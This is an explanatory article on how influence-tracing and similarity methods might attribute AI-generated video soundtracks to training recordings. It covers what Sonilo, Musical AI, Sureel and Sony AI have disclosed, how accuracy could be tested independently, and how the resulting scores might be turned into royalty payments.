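The details depend on the type of model. An autoregressive model builds a track piece by piece, and software can calculate exactly how likely the model was to produce each piece. A diffusion model starts from noise and cleans it up over many steps. Its loss varies with the amount of noise, so the software has to average over many noise levels. Sonilo hasn't disclosed which type it uses. Playback can begin before the whole track has rendered, which is consistent with an autoregressive model, but faster diffusion-type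 models can now stream too, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026).

### Unlearning as a measuring tool

Unlearning, a technique that might one day let rights holders withdraw recordings from a trained model, can also measure a recording's influence on a generated track. The software copies the model, makes the copy forget one recording, and checks how much worse the copy predicts the track. This doesn't require retraining, but the process must be repeated for every recording tested, which could mean 115,000 times.

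Choi and colleagues get round this by swapping the roles. They make the copy forget the output, as if it had been a training recording, and then check which real training recordings the copy now predicts less well:

$$\tau(\hat z, z_i) \approx L(z_i, \theta_{\setminus \hat z}) - L(z_i, \theta_0)$$

The parameters $\theta_{\setminus \hat z}$ belong to the copy that has forgotten the output. Suppose the model's loss is 1.50 on both a piano album and a techno album. After forgetting a generated piano soundtrack, the copy has a loss of 1.58 on the piano album and still 1.50 on the techno album, so the piano album scores 0.08 and the techno album scores zero. Each output needs only one round of forgetting, however many recordings the model was trained on.

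The swap reverses the original question, which was how the recording affected the output. For small changes to the model, though, both versions give nearly the same result as the influence function, which multiplies the two gradients together after adjusting for how strongly the training data constrains each parameter. That result is the same whichever of the two the model forgets. For larger changes, the two versions are not guaranteed to agree. Serrà and colleagues accept that the swapped version does not establish that the recording caused the output, and rely on earlier experiments in which the two effects were correlated.

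The forgetting itself needs some care. The obvious approach is to run training backwards and adjust the parameters so that the loss on the output goes up. If the software pushes too hard, the model forgets a great deal of music that has nothing to do with the output, and the scores become meaningless. Choi and colleagues limit the damage with this adjustment:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N} F^{-1} \nabla L(\hat z, \theta_0)$$

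The last term is the gradient of the loss on the output. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the model's fit to its training data depends on each parameter. Dividing by $F$ keeps important parameters nearly fixed and lets the others change more. The full matrix is as impractical to use as the Hessian, so the usual approximation keeps one number per parameter, the average of its squared gradients over the training data.

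Serrà and colleagues instead keep training the copy on real data while making it forget the output, and stop once the copy predicts the output about as badly as an untrained model would. To score the relative change in the loss, they divide the change by the sum of the two losses. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2, which doubles the loss, scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09. Simple subtraction would score them the same. They also use the same random noise for both measurements, so that a recording doesn't appear influential only because the second test happened to be harder.

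The model used by Choi and colleagues works with up to two minutes of audio and fills the rest of a shorter clip with silence. When the software unlearned a short clip, it mostly unlearned silence, and this seemed to affect unrelated recordings more than the clip itself. The researchers fixed the problem by ignoring the added silence during unlearning. Anyone tracing sound effects, which often last a couple of seconds, would have to watch for the same problem.

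The computing power required is probably the biggest obstacle for Sonilo. One forgetting step took Choi and colleagues about 20 minutes on an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. Measuring the loss on all 115,000 tracks then took about five hours on eight such chips, so tracing one output used roughly 40 chip-hours. At that rate, tracing 10,000 soundtracks a day, roughly what ComfyUI's calls alone might produce, would require nearly 17,000 chips running around the clock. Sonilo could instead trace a random sample, or use a faster method to pick a few hundred likely recordings and run the slower one only on those. The second option would miss any influential recording the faster method overlooked.

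### Embedding similarity

The cheapest family of methods doesn't touch the generative model. A separate AI model, called an encoder, converts every training recording into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar pieces of audio get similar lists. It does the same for the output, and the software looks for the training recordings with the closest embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

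$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and the bottom is the product of their lengths, 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

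A long track may resemble a recording for only a few bars, so software often compares short windows. Choi and colleagues used CLAP, an encoder trained on audio paired with text, to compare ten-second windows starting one second apart, and kept the highest similarity between any two. *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) applied CLAP and another encoder to the 5 million clips used to train VampNet, an open music model. Once the clips' embeddings have been computed, software can quickly search all of them for each new output.

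Measuring similarity requires only the outputs and the recordings, so a label could do it without the AI company's help. Sony's technology falls back on this method when a developer won't cooperate (Complete Music Update, 2026). But a similarity score doesn't show that a recording influenced the generated track. *Attribution-by-Design* (Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption that the most similar recording had the most influence "untenable".

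What counts as similar also depends on the encoder. One trained to recognise different versions of the same song will pick up a shared melody but may ignore the sound of the instruments. Another may do the opposite. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) tries to show what a method treats as similar by checking whether its highest-ranked recordings are unusually alike in rhythm, harmony or timbre. This could help a songwriter, who owns the melody and harmony but has no claim on how the instruments sound.

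A compromise between comparing audio and calculating gradients is to run both the output and a training recording through the generative model and compare the numbers its internal layers produce. This comparison reflects the features the generator uses, which an outside encoder may not share. However, it requires access to the model and still measures only resemblance.

Software also has to convert similarity scores into percentages, and the result depends on the formula. Suppose three catalogues have similarities of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.80 to an output. Dividing each by the total gives 36%, 34% and 30%. Softmax, a standard formula that exaggerates differences between scores, can give 75%, 22% and 3%, depending on how strongly the software applies it. A rights holder who sees "75%" in a report should therefore ask how the software calculated it. The same applies to scores calculated from gradients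 or by unlearning.

### Attribution by design

All of these methods reconstruct influence after a track has been generated. Morreale and colleagues propose designing the generator to make this unnecessary. Their design keeps the training data separate from a second catalogue of reference songs. The user picks one or more of these songs, and the system checks that the artists allow this use. The model then generates new music in that style, and the system pays for the chosen references. It logs the user's choices, so it doesn't need to estimate them.

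A user could take the guitar sound from one song and the vocal style from another, or rework one part of a solo in the style of a section from an existing recording. For users who don't know what to pick, a search system could choose references based on a written description.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, the generator MixAudio, built by the Seoul company Neutune. MixAudio takes no text. For each stem (a separate part, such as the bass or drums), it needs a reference recording to guide the timbre and playing style. It can also take a mix of existing stems to guide the harmony and tempo. The system logs both inputs. Neutune credits the reference to the owner of the recording, and the harmony and tempo to the owner of the composition. This neatly separates the two copyrights, although the researchers say they based the division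 on the model's behaviour, not on copyright law.

A log shows that a recording was used as an input, but not whether it affected the output. Kim and colleagues tested this by swapping one input at a time, and the timbre or harmony of the new stem largely changed with it. The log also doesn't cover the training data. MixAudio could reproduce a training recording that the user never selected, so Neutune runs a second program, musicDNA, to look for such copies. Even when nothing is copied, the model learned to make music from the training recordings, and a system that pays only for references pays those musicians nothing for that unless their training licence does. Training on a recording and using it in the service need separate permissions, and Neutune has both for its own recordings.

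Sonilo's users upload a video and don't normally choose a reference song. To adopt attribution by design, Sonilo could use software to pick a few licensed recordings to suit each video, condition the music on them, and log the choice. Which musicians got paid would then depend heavily on that software. This approach would also require changing how the model works, and nothing Sonilo and Musical AI have announced suggests they plan to do that.

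### What Musical AI has disclosed

Musical AI calls its technology proprietary, and no patent or technical paper describing the method appears to be public. Public descriptions mostly cover the result, which is a set of percentages by source, assessed separately for recordings and compositions. Hypebot likens the goal to a split sheet, the document on which co-writers agree who owns what share of a song.

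The most specific account comes from SOCAN Magazine, which covered Sean Power's demonstration of the technology to SOCAN members in October 2024. According to the magazine, a generative model uses data from millions of songs to create a "latent space" and makes predictions from the statistics of that space. Musical AI's technology can then determine which songs most influenced a new piece, and by what percentage.

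Many models compress audio into a much smaller set of numbers, which place each track in a "latent space" where tracks with similar features tend to lie near each other. If Musical AI looks for the training recordings closest to an output in Sonilo's own latent space, it is measuring similarity as Sonilo's model represents the audio. If it calculates how each recording shaped that space, it may be doing something closer to TRAK. The magazine's short summary is consistent with both methods, and also with one that uses its own encoder and doesn't examine the inside of the customer's model.

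Only some of these methods try to answer the counterfactual question. Musical AI promises tracking at the level of the model, which suggests that it does more than compare finished audio. But the product is also meant to be turnkey, and it has to be inexpensive to run at Sonilo's volume. Comparing embeddings or stored gradients would meet both requirements, but unlearning every soundtrack would not. This is a guess based on the economics, and Musical AI may have found a shortcut that academic researchers haven't.

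It is also unclear when Musical AI has to get involved. When it launched in 2024 as Somms.ai, it offered custom models along with attribution, according to Radio Facts' *Somms.ai Unveils AI Music Attribution Model*. SoundBreak AI used Musical AI when training its own models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musical AI raises $4.5m to scale AI attribution tech*. In those cases Musical AI could have prepared for attribution from the start. But Sonilo had already released versions 1.0 and 1.1 when it announced the partnership. Unless the two companies were already working together privately, Musical AI either needs a method that works on finished models or has to wait for Sonilo's next one.

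### How Sureel's approach differs

Sureel, a competitor that also works with Symphonic, has disclosed more because it applied for patents. *Model-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)* (Aykut and Kuhn, 2024) describes a method that begins during training. A server selects a creator, trains the model on several of that creator's works, and measures their combined influence on the model as it learns. It stores the result in a "static attribution vector", essentially a list of creators with a number for each. When the finished model generates something, the server uses the list to help decide who gets credit, then starts the payment.

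Measuring during training lets the software track how the parameters change as each batch of music goes in, but it also means that Sureel can't apply this method to a model after training. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* points out that a licence from STIM, the Swedish collecting society, therefore does little for artists hoping for money from models that Suno and Udio trained without Sureel.

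A static list is the same for every output, so on its own it would split credit the same way for a piano score and a techno track. The patent bases the decision "at least in part" on the list, which leaves room for other information. In an invented example, the list gives three creators weights of 50, 30 and 20, and a separate comparison finds that a particular output matches their music at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Multiplying each weight by its match score gives 5, 6 and 14, or 20%, 24% and 56% of the total. The third creator contributed least to the model overall but gets most of the credit for this track. Sureel may combine its information quite differently.

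Han, Liu and colleagues can separate these kinds of influence in the scores from any method. They first put the scores for different outputs on the same scale. Then they split each score into a global part, which is the recording's average over all outputs, a group part shared by outputs with similar patterns of influence, and a specific part that belongs to one output. For example, a recording might score 5 and 3 for two piano tracks, and 1 and −1 for two techno tracks. Its global part is 2, the average of all four scores. The piano tracks average 4, which is 2 above the global part, so their group part is 2. The first piano track's specific part is the remaining 1 (5 = 2 + 2 + 1). Sureel's static list seems closest to the global part. Musical AI's percentages could contain all three parts, and its reports would be easier to interpret if the company said whether they do.

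Sureel seems to use more than one method. An undated version of its website describes a system for images that needs the training set in advance, and afterwards only the user's text prompt and the finished image. Sureel says this is enough to give every creator a percentage. A second patent application, listed in IP Author's *Input-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)*, appears to start from the user's request. In late May 2026 the application was still under examination, and the examiner had objected that the idea was too obvious to patent.

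A patent shows that an inventor's idea was new enough, but not that the percentages are accurate. It still gives rights holders and researchers something to examine and criticise. Houghton (2026) reported in *Music Tech News* that Warner Music Group was acquiring Sureel. Because Warner is one of the rights holders that attribution could pay, independent musicians may now have another reason to ask how Sureel's scores work.

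### What changes when a video prompts the music?

In theory, the attribution method of Serrà and colleagues needs little change to handle music generated from video. They wrote it for any condition, the term for whatever guides a model's output, such as text, lyrics, other audio or a video. The model's loss depends on both the audio and this condition. They tested the method on images with no condition, with category labels and with captions. Replacing the caption with a numerical summary of a video leaves the formulas unchanged, but the scores might not be equally reliable, since none of these experiments used video.

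The attribution software needs the input that the music model received. Sonilo calls its models "video-native", which suggests that information from the footage goes into the music model directly, but it could also mean that other software writes a musical description of the video first. If the model receives a description, Musical AI could treat Sonilo like any text-to-music system, provided Sonilo kept the description. If the model receives information directly from the footage, Musical AI would need the footage or the numbers derived from it, plus any instructions that the user typed afterwards. Storing only the numbers would be safer, because a studio with an unreleased film may not want its footage passed to a third company.

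Attribution that leaves out the video could credit the wrong recordings. If a soundtrack's drums land on seven irregular cuts in a car advert, a model that receives the video can largely predict where the hits will fall, whichever recordings it learned from. Without the video, the rhythm looks like something the model learned from its training data, and a recording with a similar pattern could get credit for the video editor's timing. Embedding similarity has this weakness by default because it compares only the audio.

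Attributing music generated for video also involves film-makers and editors, whom a music attribution report would normally omit. A model may learn which music suits which pictures by training on clips that already have soundtracks. Removing one of those clips removes both the music and the example of how someone matched it to a scene. The influence score therefore measures the pair's effect, and the formulas can't separate the composer's share from the film-maker's or editor's. Sonilo hasn't disclosed whether it trained on such pairs or, if so, where they came from.

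## How accurate is the tracing, and who can check it?

If Musical AI reports that a trio's album contributed 4% of a soundtrack, neither the trio nor Sonilo can look up the true figure. A wrong percentage may therefore go unnoticed for as long as the model is in use.

To measure accuracy, researchers have to create cases in which they know the answer. Some retrain a model without part of its training data and measure what changes. Others train a model further on a few chosen recordings and check whether tracing software can find them among thousands of decoys. Both methods take a lot of computing, so most published tests use small models or small amounts of extra training. None of these tests covers Sonilo's model, and none appears to cover Musical AI's software.

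### Checking scores by retraining

The effect of one recording can be too small to distinguish from the random differences between training runs, so researchers usually test many recordings together. A common measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train many models, each on a different random part of the data, and pick an output to explain. For each model, they add up the influence scores of the recordings it learned from. If the sums are 9, 6 and 3 for three models, the first should be best at predicting the output and the third worst. The researchers then measure how well each model predicts it. The score is the correlation between the sums and these measurements, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

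*ARIA*, by Han, Panahi and Tatar, reports scores for four methods on a model that composes piano music as notes, not audio. TRAK, averaged over ten models, scored highest at 0.318. TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training, scored 0.149. GradDot, which multiplies the gradients, scored 0.089, and correcting for the gradients' size raised this to 0.112.

Squaring the correlation gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation between the retrained models the scores explain, and even TRAK's explained only about a tenth. Some of the rest is chance, which no method could predict. TRAK's scores are far better than guessing, but too imprecise to show whether the trio deserves 4% or 2%.

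This test was possible because the piano model takes little compute to retrain. Han, Panahi and Tatar considered the test infeasible for the audio model they studied next.

Han, Liu and colleagues found a way to test attribution in audio models with less computing power. They fine-tuned two existing models, MusicGen and InspireMusic, each in two sizes, by training them further on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model generated 480 outputs from 96 text prompts. To test an attribution method, the researchers removed the 3,000 segments it ranked highest for a prompt and repeated only the fine-tuning. They compared the result with a model fine-tuned without 3,000 randomly chosen segments.

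They ran this test on GradDot and TRAK. In all four models, removing the segments that either method picked did more damage than removing random ones, and removing TRAK's picks did the most. The effects were small. In the smaller MusicGen, removing TRAK's picks for a prompt lowered the probability that the model gave to each small unit of the matching outputs by about 0.7% more than it did for related outputs. In the smaller InspireMusic, the difference was about 2.3%.

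This is the best public evidence that gradient-based tracing detects real influence in audio models. But each test removed a tenth of the fine-tuning data, about 3,000 segments. The trio's ten-track album would supply about 30 on average, a hundredth of that amount. The test also doesn't check percentages, so a method could pick the right 3,000 segments and still divide the credit among them badly.

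### The same recordings every time

An attribution report should depend on the output. Han, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each method's scores was the same for all 480 outputs, whatever the prompt. The table gives the results for the larger version of each model. LoGra is an influence-function method that uses compressed gradients.

| Method | MusicGen | InspireMusic |
|---|---|---|
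| TracIn | 13.9% | 65.1% |
| GradDot | 13.1% | 40.3% |
| LoGra | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| TRAK | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Expected by chance | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the variation in TracIn's scores for InspireMusic was unrelated to which track the model had generated. A royalty system that used those scores without adjustment would keep crediting many of the same musicians, whatever kind of music customers generated.

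This is only partly error. When the researchers removed the segments with the highest scores across all outputs, the models did worse on outputs in general. Some recordings apparently contribute to everything a model generates. Their owners may well deserve payment for that, but a report that includes this general contribution in the credit for one soundtrack is misleading about that soundtrack.

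The problem was much worse at some stages of the audio model that Han, Panahi and Tatar studied. The model generates music in three stages, from broad structure to fine acoustic detail, and they scored each stage separately for 7,148 test tracks. They calculated the average correlation between the scores for different tracks, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. For TRAK, the figure was 0.08 at the first stage, 0.99 at the second and 0.64 at the third. At the second stage, TRAK produced practically the same ranking for every track.

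TRAK also showed this problem least of any method in MusicGen and InspireMusic. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on another. Musical AI's system would need testing on Sonilo's own model, probably again after each major release.

The check uses only the scores, so it doesn't require retraining a model. On the piano model, where retraining was possible, it ranked the four methods in the same order as the linear datamodeling score. But a program that made up random percentages would also pass easily, because it would produce a different list each time. The check can therefore expose a bad system, but passing it isn't evidence that the attributions are correct.

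### Planting recordings for the software to find

Yu and Liu (2026), in *TRUEMUSE*, made 648 fine-tuned copies from three open text-to-music models, each trained on one to six clips that represented a particular melody, instrument, musician or genre. The copies generated 95,456 pieces of music. Yu and Liu then tested whether similarity software could find those training clips in a collection that also held 228,000 unrelated ones.

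The best of the four encoders put 39.7% of the planted clips in its top ten, and the worst put 12.9%. A random top ten would contain about 0.004% of them, so all four did far better than chance. But even the best encoder missed most of the clips, which should have been unusually easy to find, because a clip that supplies a third of a model's fine-tuning data leaves a much stronger trace than one track in a stock library.

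Results also depended on what the clips had in common. Averaged over encoders and models, the software found 46.5% of the planted clips that shared an instrument, 30.5% of those that shared a musician, 23.9% for melody and 10.1% for genre. Corton complains in *What does an attribution engine actually do?* that simple similarity methods often miss a famous guitar riff when it appears in another genre. The melody result is consistent with that complaint and is bad news for songwriters. However, some of the misses may have occurred because the model didn't use the melody it had just learned, leaving no trace for the software to find.

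The choice of generator mattered even more. The software found 48.7% of the clips behind Stable Audio Open's outputs but only 14.0% of those behind AudioLDM2's. Yu and Liu suspect that Stable Audio Open stays closer to its training clips. If so, similarity software works best on the models that copy most.

Yu and Liu trained a small add-on to match outputs with their sources, which raised the best encoder's score from 39.7% to 44.1%. But even with the add-on, the average score fell from 30.9% to 21.0% when they planted six clips per model instead of three. This trend is discouraging because Sonilo's model learned from whole catalogues.

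These numbers apply only to methods that compare audio. Yu and Liu left out methods that examine the model, because their developers had not released the code and had often tied it to particular models. Yu and Liu knew which clips they had planted but not how much each one contributed, so they could not have checked the percentage attributed to a clip.

### Sony's experiment and the headlines

Choi and colleagues at Sony AI tested their unlearning method on a varied collection of roughly 115,000 tracks, but without retraining the model. They made the model forget 40 training tracks, one at a time, and each time checked which track in the collection had the largest drop in prediction accuracy. If the method works, this should be the forgotten track itself. The test imitates the case in which a model generates an exact copy of a training track.

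With the best settings, the forgotten track had an average rank of 1.0. Its average rank was 103 when Choi's team updated only a small part of the model, and about 6,616 when the team handled silence the wrong way. Serrà and colleagues confirm that earlier unlearning methods are sensitive to their settings. Choi's team could find good settings because it knew the right answer in advance, but that answer is never known in advance for an ordinary soundtrack.

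Finding an exact copy is also the easiest task for an attribution method, and audio fingerprinting does it with far less computation. To choose between settings that passed, the researchers checked whether forgetting a track affected similar music more than dissimilar music, as measured by the encoder CLAP. With their chosen settings, the 100 most affected tracks had an average CLAP similarity of 0.66 to the forgotten one, and the 100 least affected had 0.26. It is sensible to expect a larger effect on similar music, but this means the researchers chose the settings partly by similarity, even though the method's main attraction is that it goes beyond similarity.

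The researchers then generated 16 two-minute tracks and compared the unlearning scores with those of four other methods. The correlation was 0.56 with a method that compares activity inside the generator, 0.46 with CLAP and 0.32 with CLEWS, an encoder trained to recognise different versions of a song. It was only 0.11 with the fourth method, which breaks the model's prediction down into contributions from training tracks. Unlearning also gave most of the credit to a few training tracks, while the similarity methods spread it more widely. Nobody can say which method was most accurate, because the correct attribution for these 16 tracks is unknown.

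Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) points out that Sony's method scores individual tracks and does not produce percentages for artists. Nikkei, a Japanese financial newspaper, had reported that the technology could work out that a track was, for example, 30% The Beatles and 10% Queen. Turning track scores into artist percentages requires further decisions, such as how to treat negative scores and near-duplicates. Complete Music Update also estimates that tracing one generated track costs about $250 in rented computing power, which is probably more than most people would pay for background music in a short video.

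Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group's blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* says that unlearning can trace the songs behind an output "even when nothing sounds alike". That would be its most valuable use, but the experiment didn't establish it. Testing the claim requires an output whose sources are known but sound different from it, and Choi and colleagues had none. Sony AI is more careful in its own account, writing that its researchers "believe" attribution can be determined.

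### What people can check by ear

A musician who receives an attribution report can listen to the soundtrack to judge whether it resembles their work, but not whether their work influenced it. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, *Exploring Musical Roots*, the 2024 study of the music model VampNet, found that similarity rankings from embeddings largely agreed with human judgements. This suggests that the encoders pick up much of what people hear, but it does not show that the top-ranked clips influenced the output, because the listeners judged only resemblance. The AI-tribution study has the same limit. Its 26 participants liked seeing which training songs resembled their music, but could not tell whether those songs had shaped it.

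Influence can be hard to hear. Han, Liu and colleagues grouped outputs that depended on similar sets of training segments. Two outputs from the same group shared a genre only 9% to 20% of the time, depending on the model and the method, compared with 8% for random grouping. A pianist who finds a country guitarist credited on a piano score can't conclude from that alone that the report is wrong. Listening may be more useful for checking the top names, because earlier research that Han, Liu and colleagues cite found that similarity and influence agree best on the most influential recordings.

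Copying is much easier to hear, and Kim and colleagues asked listeners to check for it in their audit of MixAudio, the generator that logs every recording a user supplies. Their swap test had given good results for the log. When they replaced the reference recording, the new part's timbre similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 typical of a part and its own reference.

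They then searched for copies of training recordings that were missing from the log. They generated 994 instrumental parts, half of them using inputs from the training data, which should be most likely to trigger copying. Four programs compared the parts with the training data. Three listeners then judged the 171 parts that at least one program had flagged, and confirmed that 32 were copies. For 31 of these, the source recording was in the collection twice, often because it had arrived first through an intermediary and then directly from its producer, and the log already listed the right owner. The remaining part copied a training recording that was not in the log.

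The model reproduced that copy in all eight attempts to regenerate the part with the same inputs, and in none of eight attempts without the accompanying music. It copied consistently under particular conditions, so a random sample of outputs could easily miss the problem. None of the 497 parts generated from unfamiliar inputs contained a confirmed unlogged copy, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The audit didn't cover bass, drums or vocals.

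The programs varied greatly in how many of the 32 known copies they found. The company's own detector, musicDNA, found 29, but it flagged 59 parts in total, so about half of its flags were false alarms. CLAP found one. Attribution researchers often use CLAP to measure similarity, so a system that relies on it could miss even near-identical copies.

The audit's main weakness is that Neutune tested its own product, and the three listeners co-wrote the study. But Neutune published the failures along with the successes and described the procedure well enough for others to repeat it on another system.

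### Does commercial use show that it works?

In the funding release distributed by Rock Paper Scissors, Musical AI calls its attribution technology "already successfully deployed". According to SOCAN Magazine, Sean Power told SOCAN's members that the technology contradicts the popular view that attribution is impossible.

No accuracy figure or outside test of Musical AI's system appears to be public. Commercial use is reasonable evidence that the software runs, fits into customers' systems and produces reports they find usable, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because customers can't see how much each training track truly influenced the output. Audio fingerprinting companies get corrected when they make mistakes, since a songwriter can play the two tracks and show that the match is wrong. A Musical AI customer who received plausible but badly wrong percentages would have little reason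 to complain.

The vendors' better argument is that royalties have never been exact. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that music markets already rely on samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. If musicians accept performance royalties based on rough estimates of how often a song was played, it seems unfair to demand perfect attribution.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of error. Suppose each report gets the trio's share wrong by about one percentage point, at random, in either direction. Over 10,000 soundtracks, the errors mostly cancel out, and the average is off by about a hundredth of a point. But if the software underestimates the share by one point every time, the average is still one point too low after 10,000 soundtracks. Consistent errors like this can come from the tendency to credit the same recordings for everything, or from an encoder that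 captures timbre but misses melody. Even random errors can matter. Kim and colleagues, citing *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), note that payment schemes built on influence scores are sensitive to noise in the estimates.

A sampling survey also has a known margin of error. Musical AI could get much closer to the standard of existing royalty systems by publishing one for its tracing.

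### What an independent check would require

Corton, a veteran of music publishing, wants attribution engines to be run by companies with no connection to any AI platform or rights holder. A strict version of this rule would exclude most of the field. Musical AI works with AI platforms and rights holders, Warner was in the process of buying Sureel, and Sony AI belongs to the same group as a major record label. It would be easier to let companies with these ties build the engines and have someone else test them.

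An outside tester could start with a few inexpensive checks:

- Submit the same soundtrack several times, including once as a compressed file. The percentages should hardly change.
- Slip recordings that the model never learned from into the list of possible sources. Any credit they receive is an error.
- Compare the reports for a thousand unrelated soundtracks, to see whether the same recordings keep appearing.

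The tester would need a complete and trustworthy list of the training data, because a decoy is useless if the model was trained on a copy from another supplier. The test would also require that Musical AI couldn't tell the decoys from the real sources, which may be difficult to ensure if its method requires direct access to the training data.

Passing these checks would show that the system is stable and avoids some obvious mistakes. To find out whether it measures influence, someone has to retrain the model without some of the recordings. Sonilo would have to provide the exact version of the model, the training program and data, and the inputs behind each test soundtrack, including the video or the information taken from it. Musical AI should submit its percentages before the retraining starts, so that it can't adjust them to fit the results.

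The tester would then train the model several times on the full data and several times without each of a few chosen catalogues. An invented example with three runs of each shows why the repeats matter:

| Training data | Loss on one soundtrack |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.99, 2.00, 2.01 |
| Without catalogue A | 2.09, 2.10, 2.11 |
| Without catalogue B | 1.99, 2.01, 2.03 |

Removing A raises the average loss by 0.10, far more than the variation between runs. Removing B raises it by 0.01, which could easily be chance. If Musical AI had reported 10% for A and 40% for B, it would need to explain why removing B had the smaller effect. One possible explanation is that a third catalogue contains much of the same music as B, so the tester should also remove overlapping catalogues together.

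Even this small test takes nine training runs, and a useful test would cover more catalogues and many soundtracks. Sonilo could save money by using a smaller version of its model, but the results might not hold for the full model. When Han, Liu and colleagues moved from the smaller InspireMusic to the larger one, the part of TracIn's scores that was the same for every output rose from 45% to 65%. Sonilo could also fine-tune an existing model with and without chosen recordings, as they did, but that would not test the original training data.

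Comparing rival engines is cheaper than retraining, and if engines that claim to measure the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong. Sonilo could send the same soundtracks to Musical AI and Sureel, and have a university team run TRAK on them. Everyone would first have to agree on what to measure. Corton distinguishes mathematical similarity, causal influence and what a listener recognises, and two good engines could disagree because they weigh these differently.

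Agreement between engines is harder to interpret. In Choi's experiment, CLAP and CLEWS agreed well, presumably because both use an outside encoder to compare finished audio. Two commercial engines built on similar encoders could agree just as well and make the same mistakes. Agreement between an engine that compares audio and one that calculates gradients would be more convincing, and even more so if both had predicted the results of removing a catalogue.

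A single musician can't demand any of this, but the larger organisations can. Shutterstock and Symphonic could insist that their licences with Sonilo include the right to test the attribution. SOCAN, which is already exploring guidelines with Musical AI, could ask for error rates as well as a demonstration. Musical AI wouldn't have to give away its method, since the results of the repeat and decoy tests reveal very little about how the software works.

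## How could influence scores become payments?

Influence scores can only divide money that Sonilo has agreed to share. That money comes from subscriptions, fees from developers, and contracts with larger companies.

### What a soundtrack brings in

Sonilo described its four plans in a July 2026 comparison with its competitor Mubert. IndieBots' *Sonilo*, an entry in a directory of AI tools for game developers, listed the same subscription prices on 21 November. Premium's monthly allowance has since grown from 70,000 to 100,000 credits, according to Sonilo's website, which also offers the first month of Pro for $5.99.

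| Plan | Price per month | Per month if billed yearly | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | 2,000 every two weeks |
| Pro | $14.99 | $11.99 | 30,000 a month |
| Premium | $29.99 | $23.99 | 100,000 a month |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated | Negotiated |

Music for a video uses 18 credits per second, so Pro covers about 27 one-minute soundtracks a month. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays about 54 cents per minute of music, while one who makes a single soundtrack that month pays $14.99 for it.

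Developers who build Sonilo into their own software also pay 54 cents a minute. Sonilo's *How to Estimate AI Music API Cost Before Generation* gives this as the standard rate in August, along with 13.5 cents a minute for music from a text description. Sonilo bills every version separately, so a developer who requests three versions of a one-minute soundtrack pays $1.62, even if only one is usable. In May, Sonilo charged 37.8 cents a minute to developers who bought at least 10,000 minutes at a time, and negotiated prices for purchases above 30,000 minutes.

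If each of the 10,000 daily calls from ComfyUI produced one minute of music at 37.8 cents, they would bring in about $1.4 million a year. This is a rough estimate, because Sonilo's terms with ComfyUI are private and many of the calls may be for shorter clips. For comparison, Suno has reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million, and Warner's artists and songwriters will get a share of Suno's revenue, according to Axios.

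Sonilo has not disclosed what percentage of its revenue goes to rights holders, whether it deducts costs first, or how it divides the money among them. The deduction could matter more than the percentage. If Sonilo took in $100,000 and spent $90,000, a 20% share of revenue would be $20,000, but a 20% share of profit would be $2,000. Hypebot advises artists to ask whether they will be paid through an upfront fee, generated outputs, a revenue share or some combination, and whether there is a guaranteed minimum.

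Subscriptions need an additional rule, because a subscriber doesn't pay for each soundtrack. Suppose one Pro subscriber makes a single piano soundtrack in a month and another makes 27 techno tracks. If Sonilo pooled their $29.98 and divided it equally among the 28 soundtracks, the piano soundtrack would account for $1.07. If it kept each subscriber's money separate, the piano soundtrack would account for the full $14.99. Streaming services face the same choice. Spotify pools the money, while SoundCloud has used a system that keeps each listener's money separate.

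### Three ways to pay three catalogues

The simplest contract is a fixed fee, which stays the same whatever Sonilo earns. The alternatives divide a share of revenue in proportion to either the number of tracks or their influence. The table applies both methods of division to a hypothetical pool of $10,000.

| Catalogue | Tracks | Influence | Pro-rata payment | Influence-based payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
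| A | 1,000 | 60% | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| B | 8,000 | 30% | $8,000 | $3,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Switching from pro-rata to influence-based payments moves $5,000 from B to A. A's tracks go from earning $1 each to $6, and B's from $1 to less than 38 cents. This could happen if A is a small piano library that suits the videos customers upload and B is a huge collection covering genres they rarely need. C's payment stays the same because its share of the influence equals its share of the tracks.

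A fixed fee of $1 per track would match the pro-rata payments this month, but not if the pool grew or shrank. With a pool of $50,000, A would still get $1,000, compared with $5,000 under pro-rata and $30,000 under influence. With a pool of $2,000, B would still get $8,000, compared with $1,600 under pro-rata and $600 under influence. Sonilo would have to cover the fees that exceeded the pool from its other income or its investors' money.

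Pro-rata payment needs no tracing, which saves money and avoids arguments about accuracy. But it rewards volume, so B could increase its share by cutting long tracks in half or adding thousands of mediocre ones. Counting minutes instead of tracks would prevent only the splitting. Influence-based payment rewards usefulness to the model, provided the scores measure it.

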